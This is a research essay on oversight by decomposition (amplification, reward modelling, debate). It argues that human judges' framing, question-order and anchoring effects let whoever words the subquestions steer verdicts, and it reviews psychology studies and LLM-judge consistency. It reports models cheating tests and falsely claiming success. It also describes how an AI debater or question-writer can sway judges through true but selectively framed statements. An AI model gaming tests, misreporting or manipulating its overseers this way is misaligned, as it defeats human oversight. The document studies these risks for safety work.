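# Framing Effects and Inconsistent Preferences in AI Oversight by Decomposition

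## How oversight by decomposition works and what it asks of the human judge

Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems at tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Several of its best-known proposals use decomposition, in which someone splits a hard question into subquestions, a person answers some of them, and a fixed procedure turns the answers into a verdict on the original question. The main versions are amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate. They date from 2018, and all rely on short answers from human judges.

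Over decades of study, psychologists and economists have found that such answers can change with the wording of the facts (a framing effect), the question that came just before (an order effect), or the number of parts into which a description divides its subject. People's choices between two options can also contradict the prices they put on them. So the verdict of a decomposition might depend on how someone divides and phrases the question, and in some protocols the AI under supervision does this.

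The usual way to train a language model on human judgment is to show people its outputs, collect their ratings and reward the model for those rated highly. This fails when the rater cannot tell a good output from a bad one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) notes that this typically happens because the material is too technical (machine code), too complex (a corporate network) or slow to show its effects (a new gene in an ecosystem). *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a public transit system, where each new piece of evidence about a design's long-term health takes ten years to arrive.

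The rater's job gets harder as systems become more capable. Training on approval removes the mistakes that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Their examples, from models of spring 2026, are still fairly crude. On coding tasks that had no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can catch a lot of this, but they will have more trouble with a long piece of research that contains one bad but reasonable-looking assumption.

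### Three ways to split a question

In amplification, a person receives a question Q and writes a first subquestion, which the current AI answers. After seeing the answer, the person writes another, and after a fixed number of rounds gives an overall answer A. Developers then train the AI to produce A directly from Q. The improved AI helps the person answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. To reduce the human work, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate the person, and they expect that a sophisticated enough AI might one day take over the search for useful subquestions. Their experiments used a hand-written program instead of a human on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. They acknowledge that these experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

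Recursive reward modelling starts from a reward model, a program that learns from a user's feedback to score outcomes. Developers use it to train an AI agent on a simple task, then have that agent help the user evaluate a second agent on a harder one, and repeat the process with still harder tasks. To judge a novel, for instance, the user might have assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. In this example the user chooses the subquestions, but Leike and colleagues also suggest that one agent could propose the split while another looks for omissions. Omissions are risky because the agent under training may change any unscored aspect of its work in an arbitrary direction. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes at one level grow into larger ones at the next.

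In debate, the AI systems choose what the human will rule on. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes two AI agents that state answers to a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human picks the winner. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The human sees only the single path that two strong opponents chose through the full tree of arguments about Alaska and Bali. The scheme assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that claim holds, debate could in theory greatly extend what a human can judge. With perfect play and an efficient judge who makes no errors, debate settles every problem in the class PSPACE (those a computer can solve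 with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time), whereas a judge who checks answers directly can settle only those in NP, a class believed to be much smaller.

Irving and colleagues count the debaters' control over the subquestions as an advantage. Basic amplification needs a human who can think of the decisive subquestion, while debate works even when finding it takes superhuman skill. The drawback is that debaters, whose goal is to win, also choose the wording. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, observe that even debaters who say only true things have some freedom to choose which truths to present, in what order, and how to frame them.

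Much of the recent experimental work has been on debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Judges who began with less confidence gained more from the debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate to produce training rewards. It cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate did best for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the overseen system. In all four games, success fell as the overseen system grew stronger. Experiments like those in the first paper use questions with known answers, so the experimenters can score the judges. Many of the questions people would like to give to an oversight protocol are only partly of this kind.

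### A triage program as the example

Suppose a hospital is considering a program that sorts arriving emergency patients by urgency. The overseer's question is: "Is this hospital triage program safe enough to deploy?" No doctor can settle that by reading the code or paging through thousands of test cases. A small decomposition, on the pattern of the tree that Christiano and colleagues drew up for transit systems, might look like this:

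- Does the program rank seriously ill patients too low?
  - Of the past patients who turned out to need urgent care, how many did the program place in a low-priority group?
  - Do those past patients resemble the people who come to this hospital?
- Will staff catch the program's mistakes?
  - Would a nurse on a busy night notice this particular wrong ranking in time?
- Is the remaining harm acceptable?
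  - The program misses 2 emergencies in every 100 and shortens everyone's wait. Is that acceptable?
  - May it be less accurate for some groups of patients than for others, if every group does better than it does today?

Under amplification, a hospital reviewer writes this tree, gets AI help with the branches and weighs the results. Under recursive reward modelling, assistants trained on the separate branches help the reviewer score the program as a whole. Under debate, one AI says the program is safe and the other replies that it overlooks strokes in young patients. The argument narrows until a person has to decide whether one patient's chart called for urgent care, and no human reviews the rest of the tree.

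The questions at the bottom of the tree differ in what makes an answer right. The count of past patients is in the records, and a judge who gives another number is wrong. Whether a nurse would notice the ranking is also a question of fact, though nobody can look it up. Whether 2 misses in 100 are acceptable is a question of value. No record can settle it, and the judge's answer is the evidence the protocol is meant to collect. Real questions tend to mix fact and value. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argue that values are entangled with so many facts that no one can cleanly separate them when building a model. The term "seriously ill", for example, sounds medical, but it depends on someone's decision about how much risk makes an illness serious.

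If rewording a factual question changes the answer, at most one of the two answers is correct, and in principle someone can find out which. With the value question, both answers may be sincere, and there may be nothing else to check them against.

Formal work on oversight deals with this in two different ways. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define correctness by human judgment. Their motivating case is a long contract drafted by an AI, where a passage is right if careful human experts would say so. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, treat the human as a checker who may make mistakes, and they bound the chance that such a person accepts a false claim. Their guarantee covers only statements with a definite truth value, so it could apply to the count of past patients but not to the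 acceptable number of misses. For that question, only the first approach is available.

### The human oracle

To prove anything about these protocols, theorists replace the judge with a mathematical object. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, writes it as

H: X → ΔY

where X is the set of possible questions, Y the set of possible answers, and ΔY the set of probability distributions over Y. A question x goes in, and H(x) gives the probability of each answer. For the question about the nurse, H(x) might be 70% "yes" and 30% "no". The term "oracle" comes from computer science, where it means a black box that a program can consult without seeing how it works.

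The rest of the setup is a procedure M that queries the oracle. Irving says M is typically a computation over a tree, with the questions for humans at the leaves. Running M in full would require asking people every question in the tree, which is too many to be practical. An oversight protocol such as debate is a way to find out what M would output while asking people only a few of the questions.

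Disagreement between two doctors and wavering by one doctor both appear as spread in H(x). M can deal with this spread by asking again, because repeated answers are independent in the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the response to each query as an independent random variable, and Holland and colleagues state explicitly that this includes repeats of the same query. Suppose 70% of judges would answer the nurse question correctly. A single answer is then wrong 30% of the time, but the majority of 25 independent answers is wrong less than 2% of the time. In practice, independence requires asking different people, since the same nurse will remember her earlier answer.

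Another strict assumption is that the distribution H(x) depends only on the text x, and not on the time of day, the judge's fatigue, or what the judge read beforehand. (Zhang and colleagues account for fatigue by capping the number of rounds.) Repetition helps only against random error. If a particular phrasing lowers the share of correct answers to 40%, the majority of 25 judges is right only about 15% of the time, so asking more people makes the result worse. Irving and Askell also note that majority votes can improve or reduce accuracy, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight.

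### Three requirements on the judge

A tree of questions gives a trustworthy verdict only if the human's answers meet certain conditions, which we can identify by looking at what happens when someone uses the tree.

Whoever writes a leaf has to pick one wording out of many. "The program misses 2 emergencies in every 100" and "the program catches 98 emergencies in every 100" describe the same program. If judges accept one and reject the other, the verdict depends on which wording the writer chose. So the judge must give the same answer, H(x) = H(x′), whenever x and x′ are wordings of the same question.

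A judge also answers the leaf questions in some order, often several in one sitting. A reviewer who has just read the chart of a patient who died in the waiting room may answer the next question more harshly than one who has just read about shorter queues. Earlier questions must therefore affect later answers only through the relevant information they contain.

Finally, somebody has to combine the answers to the parts. If y₁, …, yₙ are those answers and c is the rule that combines them, then c(y₁, …, yₙ) must match the considered answer to the whole question. The target is the considered answer because the protocol should improve on the reviewer's offhand opinion of the triage program. It is something like the answer the reviewer would reach with unlimited knowledge and time, an idea philosophers discuss as reflective equilibrium.

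In the oracle model, earlier questions cannot affect the judge's answer, by definition. The model represents the judge as a function H that takes a single question as input, so a judge whose answer to x depends on what came before does not fit it. Christiano and colleagues built a similar assumption into their network by leaving out the connections that would let one question affect another, on the ground that questions "ought to be independent". Those connections are easy to leave out of software, but nobody can stop earlier questions from affecting a human reviewer in the same way.

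A theorist could repair the model by including the history in the text, so that x contains the whole transcript up to that point. Amplification more or less does this already, since the person sees the earlier subquestions and their answers before writing the next. But the same question after two different irrelevant preambles would then count as two different inputs. The theorist would still have to require the same answer to both, which is again the requirement that equivalent wordings get the same answer.

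The oracle model treats two paraphrases, x and x′, as different queries because they are different strings, and it does not require H(x) to match H(x′). Suppose 70% of judges accept the program when they read that it catches 98 emergencies in 100, and 40% accept it when they read that it misses 2. The model allows such an H. A procedure M that asks 25 people the "catches" version and takes the majority answer approves the program about 98% of the time. A procedure M′ that does the same with the "misses" version approves it about 15% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a randomised procedure as deciding a question if it outputs yes with probability above two thirds or below one third, so both procedures decide this one, in opposite directions. Their theorem then gives one debate protocol that reproduces M's approval and another that reproduces M′'s rejection, subject to a condition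 on how sharply each procedure reacts to small changes in probability.

The requirement about combining answers is also missing from the axioms, none of which relates H's answer on the whole question to its answers on the parts. Irving covers both requirements with the explicit premise that "M(H) is safe", meaning that the full computation gives the right result when run with the answers people actually give. The premise also covers systematic error, so where people are reliably wrong about a question, M has to get the right result by asking different ones. Irving calls this "a lot to ask of M" and then looks for protocols that require less. Someone who reads only the theorems would probably not realize how much this premise assumes about human psychology.

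The combining rule can fail even when each answer is fine by itself. Irving and colleagues thought that debate would handle evidence well when the pieces combine by a simple rule such as addition, but were unsure about the general case. Bowkis and colleagues explain one way it goes wrong. Suppose two test reports on the triage program each have a one-in-ten chance of being misleading. If their flaws are unrelated, both mislead once in a hundred cases. If both drew on the same faulty records, both can mislead as often as once in ten. A judge who sees one report at a time gives the same answers in either case, so a rule that multiplies the probabilities can make the chance that both mislead far too low when the reports share records.

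### Early warnings about the judge

Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate with Christiano and Amodei, wrote a year later with Amanda Askell that different ways of asking questions should be expected to interact differently with human biases and yield better or worse answers. They suggested, for example, that "Do you prefer A or B?" may be a less accurate question than the same one with a relevant argument attached. They described debate as an amplifier that improves results when the judge corrects a bias once somebody points it out, and worsens them when the judge welcomes statements that flatter the bias. They called for experiments with people in all the roles, since machines in 2019 could not yet debate in natural language.

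In one of their own informal trials, two debaters who knew theoretical computer science argued before a layperson over whether two classes of problems are probably equal. The layperson misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater didn't realize this, and so never corrected the mistake, though it would have been easy to correct. In a second debate, the researchers let the judge ask questions throughout, which fixed the problem. A formal oracle cannot misread a question in this sense, because whatever it returns for a text is by definition the answer to that text.

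Seven years later, Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, wrote that current protocols assume a single human can give a clear and correct judgment on each subtask. They think this assumption fails for what they call fuzzy tasks, where there are no clear criteria and experts disagree. Their example is judging how relevant one experiment is to a conclusion about a different AI system. In the triage tree, the corresponding question is whether past patients resemble future ones. The 2018 proposals do seem to make this assumption, since Irving and colleagues said that their theory modelled judges as "limited but free of error". With the stochastic oracle of 2023, judgments no longer have to be clear, because H(x) can spread over several answers, but they still have to be right often enough, or wrong in ways that M can work around.

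According to Bowkis and colleagues, decomposition helps as long as people judge each subtask more reliably than they would judge the whole. They call it an open question whether this holds for the tasks they care about. Zhang and colleagues cite a discouraging early experiment from 2020 by Saunders and others, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

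## How the wording and order of questions change the answers

The 30-point gap in approval between "catches 98" and "misses 2" in the triage example was only an illustration, but psychologists have measured gaps almost as large.

### The disease problem

The standard case comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). In short questionnaires, students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia read that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted, and they had to choose between two programs to fight it.

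The 152 people in the first group read about lives saved. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose Program A.

The second group, of 155 people, read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose Program C.

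If 200 people out of 600 live, then 400 die, so A and C are the same program, as are B and D. Support for the sure option was 50 percentage points lower when it was described by deaths instead of survivors. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Each respondent saw only one wording, so we cannot identify which individuals would have switched. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50 people in every 100 would have chosen differently under the other wording. These people violate description invariance, the requirement that a person give the same answer to equivalent descriptions of a question. A trustworthy human oracle has to meet this condition, written H(x) = H(x′).

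### Prospect theory

Under the older theory of expected utility, a person assigns a value to each final outcome, weights it by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. That theory allows someone to prefer either the sure program or the gamble, but not to switch between them when the outcomes stay the same.

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, replaces the assumption that people value final outcomes with the claim that they value changes from a reference point, the state of affairs they treat as neutral. "200 people will be saved" suggests a reference point at which everyone dies, so the 200 are a gain, while "400 people will die" suggests one at which everyone lives, so the 400 are a loss.

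In the theory, each further unit also matters less than the one before. Going from 0 to 100 lives saved feels like a bigger step than going from 500 to 600. The value curve is therefore concave for gains (it flattens as they grow), so people prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average. The curve also flattens as losses grow, which makes it convex for losses. There people prefer the gamble, because losing 600 people feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400.

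Tversky and Kahneman later fitted a formula to people's choices about money. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, gives it with their median estimates:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses.

Applying it to lives is a stretch, but it shows how the reversal arises. With the outcomes worded as lives saved:

- The sure option is worth 200^0.88, or about 106.
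- The gamble is worth ⅓ × 600^0.88, or about 93.

With the outcomes worded as deaths:

- The sure option is worth −2.25 × 400^0.88, or about −439.
- The gamble is worth ⅔ × (−2.25 × 600^0.88), or about −418.

The sure option wins in the first wording and the gamble wins in the second. The curvature causes this reversal. If the exponent were 1 instead of 0.88, both pairs would tie. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. In this calculation it multiplies both options in the second wording, so it cannot change which one wins, although people often cite loss aversion as the cause of the disease result.

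The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which are lower than moderate and high probabilities and higher than small ones. These weights help to explain another experiment from the 1981 paper, which tested the effect of splitting a question into stages. One group chose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45, and 78% took the sure $30. A second group was offered the same choice in the second stage of a game, but had a 75% chance of winning nothing and going out in the first. They had to choose before the game began, and 74% took the $30, which was sure only if they reached the second stage. For a third group, Tversky and Kahneman combined the two stages into a single choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% chose the $30.

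The second and third groups had the same chances of winning the same prizes. Tversky and Kahneman think that people in the staged version ignored the first stage and answered as if they had already passed it. Questions deep inside a decomposition often have this form. A leaf that begins "If the nurse has failed to notice the wrong ranking, which backup would you prefer?" prompts the judge to treat the failure as given. The judge might choose a different backup after seeing the overall odds.

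### Three kinds of framing, and their sizes

Results from early framing studies conflicted, partly because researchers used the word for different things. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, separated three kinds:

- **Risky-choice framing** describes the outcomes of a sure option and a gamble as gains or as losses. The disease problem is the model.
- **Attribute framing** describes one feature of one thing in positive or negative terms, and people then rate the thing.
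- **Goal framing** urges people to act, by stressing either the benefits of acting or the costs of not acting.

"Catches 98" and "misses 2" are attribute frames. They involve no choice between a sure thing and a gamble, so prospect theory's account of risk does little to explain their effect. The usual explanation is that a positive label brings good associations to mind and a negative label brings bad ones. In a classic study, Levin and Gaeth's *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (1988), consumers rated ground beef more favourably when the label read "75% lean" than when it read "25% fat", but the difference shrank once they had tasted the meat. A nurse who has used the triage program for a month might likewise be less influenced by the label than a reviewer who has read one sentence about it, and decomposition tends to produce judges like the reviewer.

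Researchers usually report the size of these effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. Estimates for risky-choice framing agree fairly well. Kühberger's first meta-analysis, in 1998, pooled more than 200 effects from about 30,000 people and found d = 0.31. Twenty years later he and a colleague repeated it with a correction for publication bias (journals' tendency to reject null results) and got 0.52. The correction raised the figure, which is a little surprising. The Many Labs project, in which many laboratories ran the same tests and counted every result, found 0.60. A survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries during the Covid pandemic found 0.61 on a closely related scale. The 1981 result is about 1.05 on that scale.

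In Kühberger's pooled analysis of more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem, 63% of people chose the sure gain and 41% chose the sure loss. DeKay and colleagues (2022) varied almost everything about the problem, including the numbers, the probabilities and whether people, animals, crops or money were at stake, and found an average gap of about 26 points. So the effect is real and general, but the gap in the famous version is about twice as large as one should expect.

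There is less evidence on attribute framing, and most of it shows an effect. One meta-analysis of 25 studies on food found a large effect on attitudes (d = 0.82) and almost none on what people intended to do (d = 0.05). The small effect on intentions is not very reassuring for oversight, since a judge's rating is more like a stated attitude than a purchase. Goal framing has weak effects. Kühberger cites effects of about 0.10 on persuasion, and many studies found none.

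The value questions at the leaves of a decomposition are often moral ones, so framing effects on moral judgment need a separate estimate. McDonald et al. (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared moral judgments under positive and negative wordings. When different people saw each wording, the effect size was 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after correction for publication bias. A small effect can still decide a close case, but a designer who took the disease problem as typical of moral judgment would overestimate the danger from framing.

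All of these studies compare descriptions that are meant to be equivalent. Debaters can also use emphasis framing, which the political scientist James Druckman distinguished from this kind. A politician can present aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as government spending, and each description brings up a different, relevant consideration. People can respond to that without being irrational. Emphasis framing is closer to ordinary argument, and debate depends on it. An overseer therefore can't simply forbid framing, because a rule strict enough to stop a debater from emphasising one side would also stop the debater from arguing.

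### Who is less affected

Nobody has yet found a group of people who are immune to framing effects and could serve as judges. According to Kühberger, time pressure makes framing effects larger and forced deliberation makes them smaller. But questionnaires that measure whether a person tends to deliberate don't consistently predict who is susceptible. Age matters slightly at most, and personality apparently doesn't matter at all.

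Skill with numbers has some influence on framing effects. Peters and Levin (2008), in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, asked people to rate each option separately as well as to choose. The choices of highly numerate people followed almost completely from their ratings. Among less numerate people, the wording had a large additional effect that their ratings could not explain. The two groups reached their choices differently, but numerate people may still be affected by the wording. Kühberger reads the evidence as showing that numeracy has only a small effect overall.

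Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave professional philosophers a version of the disease problem and found framing effects as large as those in other academics. Making the philosophers wait and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effect. Those who said they already knew about this kind of framing showed no smaller an effect.

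### Are the wordings really equivalent?

All of this counts as inconsistency only if the two wordings mean the same thing. Several researchers deny that they do.

One criticism is that the sure option is described less fully than the gamble. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, whereas the gamble's description includes both of its outcomes. When Druckman described the sure option in full, with 200 saved and 400 dead, the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger and others have made the effect grow, vanish or reverse by adding and removing such details without changing the frame. On this view, people respond to the mismatch between a sure option that contains only good news (or only bad news) and a gamble that contains both.

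*Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* tests whether framing effects come from incomplete descriptions of the options. It used nine descriptions in each frame, paired in all 81 ways, with samples of 906 and 521 people. How positive or negative the descriptions sounded explained much of the variation in choices, which prospect theory does not predict. But a considerable framing effect remained after the pairings balanced out, so incomplete description seems to explain a large part of the effect but not all of it.

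The psychologist David Mandel objects that people may not read the numbers as exact. In everyday speech, "200 people will be saved" can mean at least 200. If at least 200 of 600 people live, 300 might survive, but if at least 400 die, no more than 200 can survive. A person who reads the sentences this way is right to prefer the first program to the second. When Mandel asked people how they had read the numbers, 64% said "at least", and the framing effect appeared among them but not among those who had read the numbers as exact.

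He also tried adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the sure option when it was described in terms of lives saved, and 26% when it was described in terms of deaths. With "exactly", the shares were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. But he had only about 38 people in each condition, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with about 98 people per condition and found a strong framing effect even with the extra word. They also report classroom data from their colleague Uri Simonsohn, whose materials always include "exactly". Among 250 of his students, 63% chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25% when it was described as letting 400 die.

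Mandel disputed the replication, but the simplest form of his claim, that precise wording removes the effect, seems to be wrong. His result on how people read numbers still matters to anyone who writes questions for judges. Two judges can disagree about "misses 2 in every 100" because one reads it as a measured rate and the other as a minimum.

The deepest objection, from Sher and McKenzie's *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), is that two sentences can be true in exactly the same situations and still carry different information, because a speaker had a reason for picking one of them. People tend to call a glass half full if it was empty before, so a listener who hears "half full" learns something about the earlier water level. More generally, people tend to describe things by whichever quantity is higher than they expected. Sher and McKenzie call two frames information-equivalent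 only if the speaker's choice between them tells the listener nothing relevant. By that test, most wordings in framing experiments are not equivalent, and people who respond to them differently may be reasoning well.

There is good evidence that people make such inferences. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences like "girls do just as well as boys at math", which affirm equality but imply that boys are the standard. In two experiments with 1,593 people, those who scored higher on a separate test of picking up implied meaning were more likely to show the framing effect. If that carries over to other kinds of framing, choosing judges for their skill with language would make the problem worse.

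### When the speaker is an opponent

The defence of framing effects as good reasoning assumes that the speaker is trying to be helpful. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* distinguishes errors, which break a rational norm in the laboratory, from mistakes, which have consequences in a person's natural environment. A habit can produce errors and still serve people well in everyday conversation, but it may not serve them well against an AI that is arguing for a particular verdict.

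Suppose half of all triage programs are better than the usual standard. Helpful speakers say "catches 98" for 80% of the better programs and 30% of the worse ones, and otherwise say "misses 2". A judge who hears "catches 98" should then be 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%, confident that the program is one of the better ones. Now suppose the speaker wants approval and says "catches 98" every time. The phrase no longer helps the judge tell better programs from worse ones, so the judge's confidence should stay at 50%. A judge who still assumes the speaker is being helpful will be 23 percentage points too confident, even though the speaker's statement is true.

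People can stop using frames to convey and infer information when their interests conflict. Leong and McKenzie (2018), in *Friend or Foe?*, paired 146 students in a game where a messenger chose between two frames and a guesser tried to infer the reference point behind the choice. For 16 rounds, both players scored when the guess was right, and the messengers chose informative frames that the guessers read correctly. For the next 16 rounds, the messenger scored only when the guess was wrong. The messengers then stopped choosing frames by the reference point, and the guessers stopped drawing different conclusions from different frames.

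This is encouraging for debate, where the judge knows that both sides want to win and the opponent can offer the other wording. But the guessers had an unusually easy task. They knew the scoring rule, they saw feedback, and they had only the frame to think about. A judge in an oversight protocol may not see the question as coming from an interested party. For example, if an AI assistant drafts the subquestions in amplification, they look neutral.

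The experiments by Holmes and colleagues suggest that people also need some reason to be suspicious. In the first, among participants who did not name the boys-and-girls sentences as an influence on their answer, 77% judged boys naturally better at maths when the sentences made boys the standard, and 35% did when girls were the standard. Among participants who did name the sentences, the shares were 51% and 29%, so noticing the wording roughly halved its effect. But when the groups carried no stereotype that people wanted to resist, participants who noticed the wording were swayed as much as the rest. Most leaves in a technical decomposition involve no such stereotype, and a judge who reads "catches 98" has no prior reason to push back.

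### The order of questions

The answer to a question can also depend on which question came before it. In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked about a thousand Americans whether Bill Clinton and his vice president, Al Gore, were honest and trustworthy. Half of them heard the Clinton question first. David Moore (2002), in *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects*, reports that 50% called Clinton honest when his name came first and 57% when it followed Gore's. Gore got 68% when he came first and 60% when he followed Clinton. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points in answers to the first question asked and 3 points in answers to the second.

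The two ratings moved towards each other, as if people wanted to treat the pair alike. Moore found the opposite with two Republicans, Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole. When each was asked about second instead of first, Gingrich's rating fell from 41% to 33% and Dole's rose from 60% to 64%, so the gap widened from 19 points to 31. Someone writing a sequence of questions would have trouble predicting which pattern would occur. An AI that could try both orders on many people could measure the effect instead.

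Order effects do follow one surprising regularity. Zheng Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested this equality for pairs of yes-or-no questions A and B:

p(A yes, then B yes) + p(A no, then B no) = p(B yes, then A yes) + p(B no, then A no)

The share of people who give the same answer to both questions should not depend on the order. Among people with an opinion, 49.0% of those who heard the Clinton question first said yes to both questions and 28.9% said no to both, for a total of 77.9%. With Gore first, the shares were 56.3% and 21.3%, for a total of 77.6%. Asking about Gore first moved many people from "no to both" to "yes to both", but the total barely changed. Wang and colleagues found that this equality held well across 70 national surveys and two laboratory experiments.

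They derived it from quantum probability, the mathematics that physicists use for measurements that disturb one another. This doesn't require anything quantum in the brain. David Kellen, Henrik Singmann and William Batchelder showed in 2018 that models built on ordinary probability can satisfy the equality too. The equality should hold only if the first question gives no new information, and it failed in a Gallup poll about two disgraced baseball players, where the questions included background on each man.

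Because of this regularity, how much question order distorts the result of a decomposition depends on the rule for combining the answers. A rule that checks only whether two answers agree would give nearly the same result in either order. Order matters more when the rule requires every answer to be yes, as safety checklists usually do. In the Gallup data, 49% of people answered yes to both questions in one order and 56% in the other.

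The order of questions can affect even people who might be expected to have settled views. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested professional philosophers on pairs of moral dilemmas that many of them teach. In one case from a familiar pair, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by turning it onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, the person can save them by pushing a man in front of it. People who read the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two acts alike. The philosophers were as sensitive to order as other academics and people outside universities.

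Question order also affected the general principles that philosophers endorsed. After the dilemmas, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked them whether it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect, and their answers depended on which dilemmas they had seen first. A protocol that tries to correct unstable judgments about cases by asking the judge for a general rule may therefore get a rule that is also unstable. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiments, order effects were no smaller among philosophers who reported having a stable opinion beforehand.

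### Anchoring

An irrelevant number in an earlier question can change the answer to a later one. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price and said whether they would pay it. Then they stated the most they would pay. Students whose digits were above the median offered 57% to 107% more than the rest, depending on the product. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16.

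The students' answers were still consistent with each other. Whether their starting number was high or low, they offered more for the better of two wines. The number shifted all their offers but left the comparisons between them sensible, which is where the title comes from. A check for contradictions among one judge's answers would therefore find nothing wrong.

Later experiments cast some doubt on the size of this effect. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another experiment from the same paper, in which people said how much they would have to be paid to listen to unpleasant noises, and found a much weaker effect of the anchor. The evidence that anchors change factual estimates is stronger. Many Labs gave people a high or a low number before they guessed quantities such as the height of Mount Everest, and found larger effects than the original study in all four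 of its anchoring tests. In the triage tree, asking a judge "Does the program miss more than 10 emergencies in every 100?" would probably raise the judge's later estimate of the true figure, and asking "more than 1?" would probably lower it.

These effects also appear in the data used to train AI systems. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2024) found that people labelling text for training data judged items differently depending on the order in which they saw them. (The layout of the labelling screen matters too.) An annotator may label dozens of items in a sitting, and the final dataset doesn't record which items came before each judgment. A reward model trained on those labels can't separate what the annotator thought of an item from the effect of the earlier items.

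### AI judges

Human judgments are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model do the judging. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models for consistency by asking each question in a positive and a negative form. A judge that answers yes to "Is this text toxic?" should answer no to "Is this text non-toxic?", so giving the same answer to both is a contradiction.

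Hwang and colleagues used four tasks: judging whether an answer is truthful (1,000 examples), whether a response gives real help towards a prohibited goal (300), whether a text is toxic (1,000) and whether a sentence is grammatical (1,000). The second task is called jailbreak detection, after the tricks people use to get round a model's safety training. They turned off random variation in the answers of models that allow it. The table gives the percentage of contradictory pairs for six of the judges. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

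| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 |

Every judge gave contradictory answers on some pairs. Larger models usually did so less often, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave contradictory answers on 71% of the toxicity pairs, more than smaller Qwen models did. The smallest LLaMA model gave contradictory answers more often than the 50% expected from random guessing.

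The LLaMA models tended to answer yes and OpenAI's models tended to answer no, whatever the question. This bias was only a point or two for the large models, but Qwen 2.5 3B answered no so often that its rate of agreement was 18 points below an even split.

These figures are not directly comparable with the human ones. Hwang and colleagues negated the question and did not test gains against losses, so the table does not show that GPT-5 is less prone to framing than a person. The newest model they tested dates from August 2025, and current judges may well do better. But the average does not show the result that matters most for safety, which is that GPT-5 contradicted itself on about one jailbreak example in ten. In this task, a wrong answer lets a harmful response through.

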